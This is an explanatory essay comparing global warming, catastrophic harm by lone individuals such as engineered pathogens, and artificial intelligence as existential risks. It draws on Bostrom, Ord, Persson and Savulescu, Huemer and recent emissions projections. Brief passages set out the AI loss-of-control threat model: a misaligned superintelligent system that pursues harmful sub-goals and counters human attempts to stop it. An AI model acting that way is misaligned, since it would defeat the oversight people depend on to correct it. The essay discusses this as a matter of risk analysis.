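# Global warming, mass harm by one person, and artificial intelligence compared as existential risks

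## What makes a risk existential, and why are these three compared?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Philosophers and scientists who study such risks usually begin with a list that includes asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Global warming, mass harm by one person, and AI are all human-made, but they differ so much in how they could cause harm and in the evidence for them that ranking them takes some care.

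Global warming is the rise in the Earth's average temperature caused by burning coal, oil and gas and clearing forests, which adds carbon dioxide and other heat-trapping gases to the air. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) reported that the world was then on course for 2.1 to 3.9 °C of warming by 2100. The feared consequences include failed harvests, heat too severe for people to work in or survive, flooded coasts, and the political turmoil that could follow. Scientists understand the physics far better than the social effects, and few studies have estimated the worldwide damage from warming of 3 °C or more.

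Mass harm by one person means very large damage, deliberate or accidental, caused by one person or a handful of people without a state behind them. The leading example is an engineered pathogen, a disease agent that people have altered or built. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* points out that nuclear weapons require huge factories and rare materials, whereas a couple of people with biology doctorates might be able to make a dangerous virus in a laboratory. The maker does not have to intend harm. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice produced a mousepox strain that killed every unprotected animal and half of the vaccinated ones.

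AI means computer systems that do work that used to require human thought, such as writing, programming and planning. Its distinctive danger is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) reconstructs the argument from a few premises. Engineers could build a system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and people might then be unable to control it. A highly intelligent system would not necessarily have good goals, and almost any goal would give it reason to pursue certain sub-goals, some of them harmful to people. Vold and Harris also discuss arms races between states and the deliberate misuse of AI. Misuse overlaps with mass harm by one person, since a capable system might help someone build a weapon they could not have built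 alone.

People rank these dangers because money, political attention and workers are scarce. A government's research budget can go to vaccines or to sea walls, and a graduate can train as a virologist or as an energy engineer. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, compares problems by their scale, how few people already work on them, and how easily extra effort brings progress. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord similarly calls humanity's attention "scarce and precious". Bostrom adds that the usual ways of sharing out effort work badly for existential risks. Societies mostly learn to manage hazards by trial and error, but they cannot learn from an error that ends the species. Safety from extinction is also a global public good because everyone benefits whether or not they paid, so markets and single governments tend to supply too little of it.

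The comparison gained political weight in May 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and company executives signed a one-sentence public statement published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not mention climate change, although governments had been negotiating climate treaties for three decades. Pandemics and nuclear war were only examples, so the omission is weak evidence of what the signatories thought about warming. But the statement set the standard at extinction, which is much stricter than what most politicians mean when they call climate change an existential threat.

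### Extinction, collapse and mass death

Bostrom, who wrote the field's founding paper, sorted risks by scope (how many people are exposed) and intensity (how badly each person suffers). He called a harm endurable if its victims can recover or cope, and terminal if it kills or permanently cripples them.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
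| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Existential risks fill the bottom right cell. Bostrom defines them as risks whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classes moderate global warming as an endurable global risk, along with worldwide recessions and temporary dark ages. Runaway warming, in which the heating feeds itself as it may once have done on Venus, is last of the eleven possible causes of extinction he lists. Badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) is fourth and a genetically engineered disease is fifth. The order is rough and based on his own judgement, and he meant it as a starting point for discussion.

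Bostrom adds probability to the grid as a third dimension, by which he means the best estimate people can make with what they know. Before the first atomic bomb test, for example, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Later knowledge ruled this out, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could be certain at the time. On this view, the probability of extinction depends on the available evidence as well as the state of the world, and further research can raise or lower it substantially.

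Ord defines existential risks more briefly, as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He distinguishes three ways of losing that potential: humanity dies out, civilisation collapses beyond recovery, or civilisation survives in a terrible form it cannot escape. In a passage quoted by the research group Convergence Analysis in its comparison of the two definitions, Ord leaves the threshold vague but requires that most of the potential be gone and very little remain. He does not count a new dark age, however terrible, if it ends.

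Both definitions therefore turn on permanence, and four outcomes that newspapers tend to run together come apart:

- Extinction leaves no people.
- Unrecoverable collapse leaves people, but large-scale states, trade and industry disappear across the world and never return.
- Recoverable collapse brings the same losses for decades or centuries, after which the survivors' descendants rebuild.
- Mass death kills a great many people while institutions stay standing in most places.

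The first two are existential catastrophes. A recoverable collapse is a global catastrophe, a wider term for events that kill a large share of humanity or wreck civilisation worldwide, whether or not recovery follows. Mass death is also a global catastrophe if the share killed is large enough.

Nobody could tell in advance whether a collapse would be permanent. Bostrom thought that a ruined society might fail to recover because its predecessors had used up the easily reached coal, oil and ores, though surviving records of how things work would help it. Even after the collapse, people would not know for generations whether it was permanent. Greaves (2023) makes the same point about a worldwide dictatorship in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. An observer soon after the takeover could not know that it would last, and so could not be sure that an existential catastrophe had happened.

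The emphasis on permanence owes much to the philosopher Derek Parfit, Ord's doctoral supervisor. Parfit ended his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by imagining a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, as Times Higher Education recounts in *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers*. The survivors might eventually rebuild, but if the war killed everyone, all later generations would be lost too. Parfit therefore considered the step from 99% to 100% a greater loss than the step from peace to 99%.

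This directly affects the ranking. If a disaster killed a billion people, about 12% of the present population, and the world then recovered, it would be the deadliest event in history but not existential under either definition. In Bostrom's grid it would be an endurable global risk, and Ord would exclude it because humanity's potential would survive. Kemp and colleagues use numerical thresholds, one at the death of 10% of humanity and another at 25%, both with severe disruption of vital systems such as food supply. They reserve the term "global catastrophic risk" for the higher threshold, which a billion deaths would not reach. They also admit that the thresholds are partly arbitrary.

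Suppose one danger has a 10% chance this century of causing that billion-death disaster, and another has a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people. The expected number of deaths (probability times toll) is 100 million for the first and 82 million for the second. The first danger ranks higher if we count deaths among people now alive, but it scores zero if we count only existential risk. A strict definition of existential risk moves global warming down the list for the same reason, since its best-supported harms are grave and long-lasting but not clearly terminal.

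A definition can also be too narrow. Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, objects to counting only extinction. One of her examples is extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Humanity might last just as long, but with far fewer people alive at any time. A definition limited to extinction leaves out this loss, while Ord's can include it if the reduction is drastic enough.

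Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, attacks the idea of "potential" because what humanity could become, and which futures would be good, depend on a person's values. Ord proposes to make the world safe first and settle those values afterwards, in a long period of reflection. Kemp replies that nobody can reduce the risk to something they cannot yet define. He adds that if humanity deliberately limited its growth to stay within ecological bounds, and so never reached the stars, that choice might count as an existential disaster under Bostrom's definition. Kemp would rather keep extinction and global catastrophe as separate, countable outcomes and leave the ethics to another debate.

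The objection is strong when the loss is a future that fell short of somebody's hopes. It is much weaker against extinction or a permanent fall to subsistence farming, which nearly everyone would call a disaster, although Greaves notes that on some ethical views even early extinction would not be very bad. Most of the debate over warming, pathogens and AI is about these more obvious disasters.

Climate politics uses the word "existential" in yet another way. Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022), in *The existential risk space of climate change*, found that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, did not use the word in its fifth assessment report. The part of the sixth report on impacts applied it to sea-level rise on small island states, among other things. Huggel and colleagues call a risk existential when conditions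 threaten the survival or basic needs of a person, a community, a state or all of humanity. The meaning of "collapse" also varies. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* defines it as a steep decline in a society's capacity to provide essentials such as food, housing and security. The decline need not be worldwide or permanent. An islander who calls warming existential and a philosopher who denies it may therefore agree on the facts and differ only in how they define the word.

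### Direct and indirect risk

A danger can cause a catastrophe by its own effects, which is its direct risk. It can also make some other danger more likely or more severe, which is its indirect risk. If heat and drought starved most of humanity, that would be a direct effect of warming. If a dispute over shrinking rivers set off a nuclear war, warming would have contributed indirectly. Kemp and colleagues add a less obvious route: a hotter world might be manageable in quiet times and still prevent recovery from a war or a pandemic. (Vold and Harris use the two words in another sense. For them a nuclear war causes extinction directly if it kills everyone, and indirectly if the survivors die out later on ruined land.)

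Indirect risk makes any table of separate probabilities hard to interpret. If, for example, the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war this century were 1.0% without further warming and 1.2% with it, the extra 0.2 points would be an indirect risk of global warming. A table that lists 1.2% for war and 0.2% for warming counts that extra risk twice when the column is added up, but a table that lists nothing for warming omits a reason to cut emissions.

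Kemp concludes, more radically, that no single hazard is an existential risk. He imagines a world at 4 °C in 2075, where governments spray reflective particles into the upper air to cool the planet. Tensions rise, machine-made disinformation worsens them, and a nuclear war breaks out. The war stops the spraying, temperatures rise sharply, a modified smallpox virus escapes from an abandoned laboratory, and the last survivors eventually die. It would be odd to single out one of these events as the existential one. Kemp says the story is speculation, and it suits warming better than AI, because the argument about loss of control describes a system that could itself work against human attempts to recover. Still, his example is a good reason to include indirect effects when estimating these risks.

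### From a yearly chance to a century

Some sources give a probability per year and others a probability per century. To convert one into the other, start with the chance of getting through. If a catastrophe has probability p in any one year, the chance of avoiding it that year is 1 − p. The chance of avoiding it for a hundred years running is (1 − p) multiplied by itself a hundred times, so the chance that it happens at least once is

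1 − (1 − p)^100.

If the risk is 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding the event for a century is 0.999^100, or about 0.905, so the risk over the century is about 9.5%. Multiplying the annual risk by a hundred gives 10%, which is close enough at this level, but the shortcut fails for larger risks. A risk of 1% a year comes to about 63% a century, not 100%.

The formula assumes the same risk every year, whatever happened in the years before. That is reasonable for asteroids, but it fits poorly for warming, which accumulates, and for a technology whose power changes quickly. A danger that carries a 1% risk each year for ten years and then disappears has a century risk of 9.6%, almost the same as 0.1% a year for the full hundred, although it must be prevented much earlier. Delayed effects also complicate the count. Ord dates a climate catastrophe to the point of no return, so his figure for the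 next hundred years includes a collapse that becomes unavoidable in 2090 but happens long after 2120.

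## Who has to act for each catastrophe to happen, and what would stop them?

Billions of people cause global warming, and hardly any of them want it. They drive, heat their homes and buy manufactured goods, and one person's emissions don't measurably change the temperature. One person acting alone could release an engineered pathogen. An AI catastrophe could begin with a few companies that build a powerful system too hastily, with one of its many users, or with the system itself if people lose control of it.

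A remedy for one of these risks may do nothing for another. A carbon tax gives ordinary people a financial reason to emit less, but it would not stop someone who wants to kill everybody. Philosophers have nevertheless proposed some general remedies. Some want to change human nature so that people care more about strangers and future generations. Others ask whether governments should watch everyone closely enough, and govern the world firmly enough, to prevent anyone from carrying out the worst acts.

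### Harming, helping and the small-group mind

The philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defend an argument they first published in 2008. It starts from the claim that people can do great harm much more easily than an equal amount of good. Anyone with a car in a crowded town could kill several people today by driving into them. Hardly anyone has the chance to save as many, because a rescuer must both come across people already in danger and have the means to help them.

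Persson and Savulescu support the claim with a point about complex systems. A living body depends on many conditions at once, and losing any one of them can be fatal. A killer who removes one condition takes away all the good years the victim had left, but a rescuer who secures one condition gives the person those years only if all the others hold. They extend this point to life as a whole. A superpower could use its nuclear weapons to make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever, which they call Ultimate Harm, but nobody could guarantee that worthwhile life will last for ever.

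In the middle of the twentieth century, a few states gained the means to destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will gain such means this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), AI or attacks on computer networks. Even if only a tiny fraction of people wanted destruction on that scale, a population of billions would include some who did.

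The bioethicist Harris (2011) attacked this argument in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. He found its opening claim absurd, citing vaccines, which can protect people permanently. Persson and Savulescu reply that eradicating smallpox took a worldwide programme ten years, from 1967 to 1977, and that it had to reach even the worst-governed countries. They think a group releasing the virus at every major airport could kill at least as many people as the programme saved, and much faster.

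Their reply is convincing about single acts, but harm need not outweigh good over time, because far more people spend their working lives feeding and curing others than trying to kill them. The argument is strongest for harms that nobody can undo, since even a thousand successful vaccination campaigns would not make up for one extinction.

*Unfit for the future* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012), a summary of the book of the same name, argues that human moral feelings suit life in groups of no more than about 150 with simple tools, which is how people lived for most of their history. People feel worse about causing harm than about failing to help. They care most about the near future and about family and friends, and they feel less responsible for a bad outcome when many others contributed to it. These feelings kept the peace in a village, but they are a poor guide for people whose cars and power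 stations affect strangers a century later.

Savulescu and Persson explain climate change as a tragedy of the commons. Herdsmen who share a pasture would all gain if everyone grazed fewer cattle, but a herdsman who cuts back alone loses income while his neighbours' cattle eat the grass he left. He will hold back only if he trusts enough of the others to do the same. With billions of polluters, there is less trust, cheats are harder to spot, and no one can see the damage a single person does. Cooperation is harder still because people who cut their emissions today make sacrifices that mostly benefit people in poorer countries or later generations.

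Savulescu and Persson doubt that democracy will overcome short-sightedness about climate change. Some defenders of democracy appeal to the jury theorem, which applies to large groups of voters who judge independently. If 10,001 voters are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 49% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Savulescu and Persson expect short-sighted voters to do worse than chance on climate policy. However, real voters influence one another, and some democracies have passed legally binding limits on emissions. The theorem shows how a shared bias could do great damage, but not how strong that bias is.

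This psychology also explains warming better than it explains mass murder. It is ordinary for a driver to care more about his children than about Bangladeshis in 2100, but someone who would release a deadly virus is very unusual, and the habits of prehistoric villages do not obviously explain him. Slowing global warming would require most people to change modestly, whereas stopping the lone attacker would require changing nearly all of the few most dangerous people on Earth.

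### Changing human nature

Savulescu and Persson propose moral enhancement, which means strengthening dispositions such as altruism and the sense of justice. Parents and teachers already try to do this, but Savulescu and Persson also want scientists to look for methods of moral bioenhancement, including drugs, genetic selection and devices that act on the brain. They admit that the research has barely begun and may never succeed, and that the people who would develop and choose the treatments are the same flawed people who need them.

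Some critics see a conflict within the proposal. In their 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu warned that drugs or genetic changes that make people cleverer would speed up science and so put weapons within reach of dangerous people sooner. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, answers that faster science could also make moral enhancement possible. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, similarly argue that the proposal threatens the development of moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu reply that they never wanted to halt science. They called its progress worse in one respect, and want researchers to direct part of it towards moral enhancement.

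Coyne (2018), in *An Unfit Future*, assumes for the sake of argument that the treatments would work, but still objects. Drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas, Coyne argues that the ecological crisis is more complex than Persson and Savulescu suppose. The likelihood that nuclear weapons will be used depends on the military systems around them, so Coyne denies that people can understand the weapons simply as tools. Similarly, a shopper rarely sees the pollution from making and shipping goods, which happens elsewhere. By this reasoning, kinder shoppers would still depend on the same factories, ports and power stations. The objection is good against the claim that better motives would be enough, but weaker against the claim that they would help, since kinder voters might choose to rebuild the power stations.

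Savulescu and Persson's 2008 paper called for compulsory moral bioenhancement, though Coyne notes that they had apparently dropped the requirement by their 2012 book. Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, complain that Savulescu and Persson still did not reject compulsion. They point to the "God machine", a device that Savulescu and Persson imagined in another paper, which would remove a person's wish to do something immoral as soon as it arose. Somebody would have to control the machine and decide what counts as immoral. Sparrow (2014), in *Better living through chemistry*, argues that people living under such a machine would be unfree even if it never interfered with them, because its controllers would have power over them. He also thinks people would be much more likely to use such technology for ill than for good.

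Rakić and Ćirković think freedom is part of what makes survival worth having, so a state that took it away would already have inflicted some of the harm it meant to prevent. They recommend voluntary enhancement as an alternative to both extinction and totalitarian rule. This might help with warming, where every person who consumes less or votes differently counts. But it probably wouldn't stop a lone attacker, because someone who hopes to destroy the world is unlikely to volunteer.

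### Is it reassuring that few people are malicious?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill is more hopeful about human motives. He observes that people sometimes do good for its own sake, but rarely harm. Even the worst atrocities were mostly means to something else, such as power. He infers that a future close to the best possible is much more likely than one close to the worst.

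Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept the observation but deny that it offers much comfort. People looking after themselves and their families often harm others as a side effect, and the harm can be much larger than the benefit they wanted. Mistakes also tend to do damage, since a complex system can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right. A government might use nuclear or biological weapons to gain territory or wealth without wanting suffering for its own sake.

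The two sides are partly talking about different futures. MacAskill compares the very best futures with the very worst, and a world full of deliberate misery probably would require someone to want it, but extinction and collapse can happen without anyone wanting them. MacAskill also considers the risk of a great-power war unacceptably high and takes engineered pathogens seriously.

The rarity of malice therefore protects us only against catastrophes that require malice. Warming does not, because people cause it through ordinary activities such as cooking and travel. Rarity would be strong protection if ending civilisation took the cooperation of a million murderers. If one person were enough, the chance of disaster would depend on how many people had the means. If each person who has a weapon independently has a one-in-a-million chance of using it, the chance that at least one of a thousand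 such people does so is about 0.1%. For a million people the chance is 63%, and for ten million it is more than 99.99%.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), looks at how the world is organised rather than at moral psychology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since nobody was checking in advance how dangerous each invention would be. People also cannot uninvent a technology.

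The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means by this the present state of affairs, which has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
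- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when they believe that their security is at stake.
- People and governments have very varied motives. Many act mainly from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today) or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. This threshold is well short of an existential catastrophe. He chose it because he wanted to know what would justify drastic changes in government, and a lesser disaster could justify them too. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

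Bostrom's main example is an alternative history he calls "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

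Szilard might have tried to keep the secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to explain the danger, which would have spread the knowledge. If the American government had closed every physics department, the dismissed students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Foreign scientists would have found the method for themselves. Governments could not have removed the ingredients either, since glass, metal and batteries were everywhere. In the milder version of the story, people abandon the cities, and police raid homes for glass and execute its owners on the spot. In the worse version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble another bomb. Even then, any survivors who learned again how to make glass and electricity could use the same method.

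The danger depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if they could spend that year making a disease that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

Bostrom's example of harm by ordinary people is "worse global warming". He does not think that actual warming is a black ball, so he imagines that carbon dioxide warms the planet several times more strongly than it does, raising temperatures by 15 or 20 °C instead of 3 °C. Coal and oil might also be more plentiful and cheaper to extract, and clean energy harder to develop. The warming might hardly show at first, then come very suddenly. He adds that the catastrophe might also require that governments have no workable way to cool the planet artificially. No single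 actor in this scenario could wreck civilisation, but each person gains a little from burning fuel, and their combined emissions are devastating.

Bostrom admits in a note that such an Earth may never have been possible. The air contained about ten times as much carbon dioxide as today during the Cambrian period, some 500 million years ago, and a climate that sensitive would probably have disrupted the evolution of complex life. His more plausible version involves chlorofluorocarbons, which damaged the ozone layer and are also powerful greenhouse gases. Industry might have found far more uses for them before anyone noticed the heating.

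In "safe first strike", a few powerful states have strong reasons to attack. The superpowers of the Cold War deterred each other partly because neither could find and destroy all of the other's missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first would have escaped the worst of the damage, and each side would have feared waiting. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that everyone believes is safe turns the planet, by pure bad luck, into a strange form of matter. Physicists consider this extremely unlikely, but experts make mistakes. American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb test in 1954 would produce an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It produced 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

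| Example | Bostrom's label | Who acts | Why they act | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Type-1 | Any of a great many individuals | Rare destructive motives | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
| Safe first strike | Type-2a | A few states or other powerful organisations | Fear of rivals, or gain | Agreements that someone can enforce |
| Worse global warming | Type-2b | Very many ordinary people | Small private benefits | National rules, and a way to make every state adopt them |
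| Surprising strangelets | Type-0 | Responsible people using a technology they believe safe | Expected benefits for everyone | Greater caution by everyone able to use it |

Mass harm by one person belongs with "easy nukes". AI is harder to place, and Bostrom writes little about it in this paper. He lists it among several technologies that might one day give states strong reasons to use them destructively. In a note, he says a race to build superintelligence might be a real case like "safe first strike". The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival who takes more risks.

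Other placements are inferred from his scheme. If an AI system taught ordinary people to build a pathogen, the situation would resemble "easy nukes". If all developers cooperated, tested a system carefully and wrongly concluded that it was safe, the disaster would resemble "surprising strangelets". But the actors in every row of the table are people. An AI system that acted against its makers' intentions would be another actor with its own aims, and unlike carbon dioxide or a virus, it could make new plans in response to attempts to stop it. The scheme covers the human decisions that lead to such a system better than what happens afterwards.

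Bostrom also gives a reason to doubt that moral enhancement would do much against lone attackers. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with some future weapon. It might be one or several hundred. He suggests treating each tenfold range, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100, as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers covers only about 0.3 of a tenfold range, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3. If the uncertainty spans four such ranges, halving the number would prevent the catastrophe in about 7.5% of cases (0.3 ÷ 4). Bostrom himself estimates that it would reduce the risk by roughly 5 or 10%.

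The outlook is little better for harms that ordinary people cause. He imagines an action that saves a person some share of annual income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might tempt half of humanity. If people became twice as altruistic, and it took 2% rather than 1% to tempt them, they would avert disaster only if the saving lay between those figures. He sees more promise where few actors are involved, since friendlier attitudes in two rival governments could prevent a war. The same hope would apply to an AI race with only a handful of serious competitors.

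### Huemer's case for an intrusive state

In *The Case for Tyranny*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument, which he presents as the one important objection to libertarianism that he finds hard to answer. Despite the title, he argues only that a very intrusive state might be necessary, and does not defend censorship or prison camps.

Huemer begins with the value of the future. If humanity lasts another million years with a population of 8 billion and lives of 80 years, about 100 trillion people will live. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 100 million lives. He also argues that as technology advances, people can produce larger effects at lower cost, and they can turn nearly any useful power to harmful ends. For example, a murderer could design a disease with the same tools a doctor uses to design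 a cure. If these trends continue, he predicts, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily. He adds that people are so diverse that, among 8 billion, somebody will think destroying everything is a good idea.

Huemer then considers what might prevent one person from causing mass harm. Governments could restrict the most dangerous technologies, as they have done with nuclear weapons, but he doubts that they could do so when there are many such technologies and nobody can foresee every misuse. Developing defences would also require foreseeing the threats, and he thinks attacking is usually cheaper than defending. He gives the example of the Soviet Union considering missile defences, to which the American defence secretary Robert McNamara replied that the United States would build more missiles, which cost less than the defences. The remaining option he describes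 is constant surveillance of everyone, especially government officials. He ends his list with a better alternative, which he leaves blank for readers to fill in.

One suggestion was that humanity might spread to other planets before a single person could destroy it. Huemer answered that such weapons seem much closer than settlements on other planets. Others proposed moral improvement. He replied that people still commit suicide and murder, even though evolution has shaped them to survive and every culture teaches them not to kill. Such influences can make murder rare, but not rare enough when any of 8 billion people could end the species. His reply agrees with Bostrom's arithmetic, and together they suggest that moral enhancement would be a much better response to warming than to lone attackers.

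The weakest premise is the prediction about technology. Tools have become stronger and cheaper for centuries, but that trend can stop before anyone is able to do anything they want. Bostrom notes that more than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no group without a state behind it was believed ever to have had one. The physics of making these weapons happened to be difficult and remained so. Huemer gives a good reason to worry about technologies that are getting easier to use, with biology as the leading case, but he does not show that one of them must put the whole world at the mercy of any individual.

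### Would surveillance and world government make people safer?

In Bostrom's example of the strongest form of surveillance, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer network. AI programs would flag suspicious activity to human officers, who could question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He argues that governments would have to prepare it in advance, because it would take years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread online within days.

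He presents this as one consideration among many and does not recommend the system overall. He thinks protecting against every kind of black ball would require both this sort of policing and a global authority able to stop states from fighting or sheltering attackers. Either could exist without the other, and better policing at home might even make war between states more likely.

Even excellent policing would not be enough in the worst cases. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,200 people worldwide. If each tried once and the police stopped 99.9% of them, about eight would succeed. Civilisation could survive eight nuclear explosions in cities, horrific as they would be, but little of it would remain after eight releases of a virus that kills billions. The police would also jail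 innocent people. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might accept a hundred innocent prisoners for every real plotter, which at these numbers would mean about 820,000.

Governments that watch for dangerous individuals are themselves dangerous. Huemer writes that, until now, only governments could kill more than a few thousand people. When a reader objected that the state itself is an existential risk, he agreed, but answered that the danger from states does not remove the danger from individuals. That is true, but states have been the deadliest actors in history, so a remedy that gives them more power has to prevent more harm than it enables. Bostrom himself notes that the bloodiest wars depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and persuade its citizens. He also considers whether rulers with an AI police force and robot workers might kill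 much of their own population, since they would no longer fear revolt or need the labour. He thinks such rulers would usually have less reason to do so, because they would already be secure and rich.

A surveillance state might also be permanent. Rakić and Ćirković expect a future totalitarian regime to be more stable than past ones, because better technology would leave opponents nowhere private to meet. World government would add to the danger by removing foreign rivals and places of refuge. On Ord's definition, a terrible regime that humanity could never escape would be an existential catastrophe, so its probability should be counted alongside that of extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that surveillance cut the risk of extinction by a lone attacker this century from 3% to 1%, but created a 2.5% risk of permanent tyranny. Someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad should reject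 surveillance, but someone who thought permanent tyranny half as bad as extinction should accept it, because the added risk of tyranny would then be only as bad as a 1.25-point rise in extinction risk, less than the 2 points removed.

To reduce the danger, Bostrom suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before anyone could use the system, and showing officials only the details they need. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times could prevent a more brutal one begun in panic. These safeguards are speculative, and he admits that people might subvert them.

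Huemer gives defence too little credit. In his missile example, each new warhead cost less than the means to stop it, but the balance may be different for disease. Air filtration, one of the protective technologies Bostrom wants to promote, works against airborne germs in general, so defenders do not have to guess which one they will face. Early detection of outbreaks has the same advantage. Bostrom proposes speeding up such protections and slowing down the most dangerous research, so that defences are ready before the weapons or soon after. But he also warns that some weapons may never have a good defence.

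Governments can also watch particular activities without watching everybody. Bostrom mentions background checks for staff in some laboratories, and a rule that researchers order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of making it on their own machines. These measures would do little against a weapon made of glass and batteries, but they could work against a pathogen that requires special materials and skills, at least until the methods become simple enough for anyone to use. Building the most powerful AI systems could be even easier to supervise if only a few organisations could do it, though that advantage would shrink as more people obtained copies of the finished systems.

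Emissions take decades to reach dangerous levels, as Bostrom points out, so governments can limit global warming without surveillance of individuals. They can penalise polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. The difficulty is getting enough states to adopt the rules, and the record of international cooperation is mixed. The Cold War powers spent more than $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, and the world has never abolished them. But under the Montreal Protocol, states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without a world government or any change in people's moral psychology. Carbon dioxide is a harder case because it comes from so much of the economy. In Bostrom's argument, however, the "worse global warming" that would justify a world authority is a rise of 15 or 20 °C.

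## Could global warming end civilisation or the human species?

If governments keep their current policies, the world will probably warm by a little under 3 °C by 2100, far less than the 15 or 20 °C in Bostrom's hypothetical example. Whether warming could end civilisation depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit, how much warming the gas causes, and how much damage the warming does. The evidence is weaker at each step. Statisticians can add up the coal that power stations burn, and physicists can estimate the temperature response to within a factor of about two, but no industrial society has experienced 5 °C of warming.

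### How much will people emit?

In 2025 people released greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, counting methane and other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause similar warming. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) summarises the source of this figure, the latest annual Emissions Gap Report by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015, but have grown by only 0.8% a year since 2016. The 2025 total was close to that of 2024, and UNEP cannot yet tell whether emissions have peaked. A later estimate by the Global Carbon Budget, an annual scientific count, showed a 0.4% fall in carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, according to La Opinión's *Cinco años sin avances*.

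A peak in emissions would not stop the warming, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air. UNEP calculates that every five years of emissions at the present rate add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and raise peak warming by around 0.1 °C, as Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports. Temperatures will level off only when people add no more carbon dioxide than they remove.

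Several groups estimate the global temperature in 2100 under current policies. UNEP published its latest figures in October 2026. Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that assesses governments' climate policies, published its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) in November. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) calculated the warming from a new set of emission pathways that climate modellers will use for the next IPCC report.

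| Who made the estimate | What governments do | Warming by 2100 above pre-industrial levels |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP | Continue current policies | 2.8 °C |
| UNEP | Keep their climate pledges | 2.6 °C |
| UNEP | Also meet their net-zero targets | 2.1 °C |
| Climate Action Tracker | Continue current policies | 2.7 °C (range 2.2–3.4) |
| Climate Action Tracker | Meet every target they have announced | 1.9 °C |
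| Hausfather, "medium" pathway | Freeze policies as they stood in 2025 | 2.9 °C (range 2.2–3.9) |
| Hausfather, "high" pathway | Roll back existing policies | 3.3 °C (range 2.6–4.4) |

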